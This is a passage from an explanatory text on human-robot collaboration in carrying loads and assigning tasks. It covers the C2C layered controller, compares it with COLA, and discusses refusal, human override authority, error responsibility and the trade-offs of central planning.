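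In follower mode, the person decides where the load goes and the robot helps to support it. People may find a similar division natural. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) tested a physical task in which position and force could each be controlled by either the person or the robot. On a scale from −2 to 2, people rated the robot's usefulness at 1.04 when they controlled position and it controlled force, and at −0.01 when the roles were reversed. A robot that controlled both scored 0.66, which was not significantly lower than the best result.

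### A central path for the load

A robot that relies on touch alone cannot plan a route around obstacles it has not reached. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, combined a central route with local control in a system called C2C. It has three layers:

- *Guidance*, once every two seconds. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, looks at two maps of the area and proposes a path for the load by choosing from numbered points. Ordinary geometric software rejects paths that would hit something and selects the shortest one left.
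- *Coordination*, twice a second. A learned policy adjusts the robot's walking, posture and wrists to suit its partner and the load.
- *Body control*, 100 times a second. The robot calculates the force for each joint while keeping within its physical limits and a safe distance from obstacles and people.

If the load moves at half a metre per second, it travels 1 metre between guidance updates, 25 centimetres between coordination updates and half a centimetre between body-control updates. A delay that would hardly affect the route could make the robot fall if it occurred in body control.

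The central path describes only where the load should go. The robot works out where its hands belong from their fixed positions on the load. The person is free to walk and grip as they like, but cannot ignore the path completely because both partners are holding the same object.

The two systems divide central and local information differently:

| | COLA | C2C |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information in training | The object's exact position and velocity | A central critic that assesses both carriers' actions |
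| Route | The person's pushes, or a speed command in leader mode | One central path for the load |
| Information about the partner | The robot's own joints | Cameras that track the person's movements |
| Choice of the robot's movements | Its own policy | Its own policy, guided by the central path |
| Balance | Controlled locally | Controlled locally |

C2C's physical trials are probably not independent evidence, because their completion times match those of the comparison robots in HALO's trials. Across three tasks, the robot trained with a learning partner succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, and the one trained with a scripted partner succeeded in nine. In a further demonstration, two humanoids and one person carried a load together.

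The camera tracking is a serious limitation outside a laboratory. C2C uses it to supply the partner's position, speed and posture, so the robot depends on equipment in the room even though it chooses its own movements. COLA avoids this dependence but gives the robot less information about its surroundings.

### Delays, refusals and errors

The advantages and risks of each arrangement depend on how much the planner controls:

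| | Planner commands movements | Planner assigns tasks | Each partner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Movement has to stop safely at once | Each can finish the current task | Work can continue |
| Delay | A fraction of a second may be dangerous | Partners may wait between tasks | No network delay, but each has to interpret the other |
| Person's workload | Constant instructions to follow | Little planning | Has to plan and watch the robot |
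| Freedom to refuse | Refusing breaks the joint movement | Possible if the planner can reassign the task | Full control of their own actions |
| Responsibility for errors | Mostly with the planner and its operators | Divided between the assignment and the work | Divided between partners who may have misread each other |

The design needs to include a safe response to failure. If C2C cannot find a valid path, the robot stops walking. It also stops and holds its posture if its body controller finds no safe solution or something comes within 15 centimetres. These local safeguards need no new instruction from the guidance layer.

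A refusal costs less if the robot learns of it in time to follow the person, as with human errors in the two-device example.

The human can also correct the planner by refusing an assignment. If the planner in that example picks the wrong device one time in five and the human always obeys, the team's average reward is 8.8. If the human refuses exactly those assignments and the robot follows, the average is 10.

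This freedom does little good if it is hard to use. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues deliberately made it awkward to reject the robot's assignments, so that the robot could take the lead from somebody who was performing badly. To reject one, people had to mark the task as done on the tablet and then mark the block as returned. A low number of rejections in such a system would not show that people were happy with their assignments.

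*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research into six categories, and separates two kinds of authority. One category covers who controls which tasks during the work, which can change from moment to moment. Another covers the human's power to override the system, which has to exist however the tasks are divided. A robot can therefore assign most of the work while a human keeps the power to override it.

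Whoever can prevent an error should be responsible for it. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues told their participants that the robot might make mistakes and that each misplaced block would cost them a dollar. Neither statement was true. But in a real workplace, such a rule would make people pay for the robot's errors, and those errors would be harder to avoid because the way of refusing is awkward.

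Records can help find the cause of an error. In the Lego experiment, every team member sent a message when starting and finishing a job, so an investigator could tell a bad schedule from a job done badly. Physical coordination is harder to reconstruct, because a dropped table may result from an unclear push, a wrong response or both. Zhang and colleagues also tested a decision-tree policy, whose choices an engineer can follow step by step. With three simulated carriers, it succeeded 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a neural network.

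### The case for and against central assignment

Software can compare far more allocations than a person can, while taking everyone's workload into account. Finding the best schedule under strict time limits is NP-hard, and participants in the Lego experiment needed about five minutes to produce a plan that was worse than the robot's. Central assignment also corrects people's tendency to take on too much work, and many people are glad not to have to plan.

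Its weakness is that the plan depends on estimates that go out of date. In the Lego experiment, assembly took 585 seconds on average in a participant's first trial and 519 in the third. Practice changed the assembly time about as much as letting the robot allocate the jobs did. In a factory, tiredness, a missing tool or an urgent order could change it again, and the person working there may notice first. Gombolay and colleagues cite an earlier study of aircraft carrier decks in which experienced operators sometimes produced better plans than optimisation software.

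A participant who enjoys a rest from planning for 15 minutes may feel differently after a year of having a machine choose every task. Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating the team, but they also call for a long-term study with manufacturing workers.
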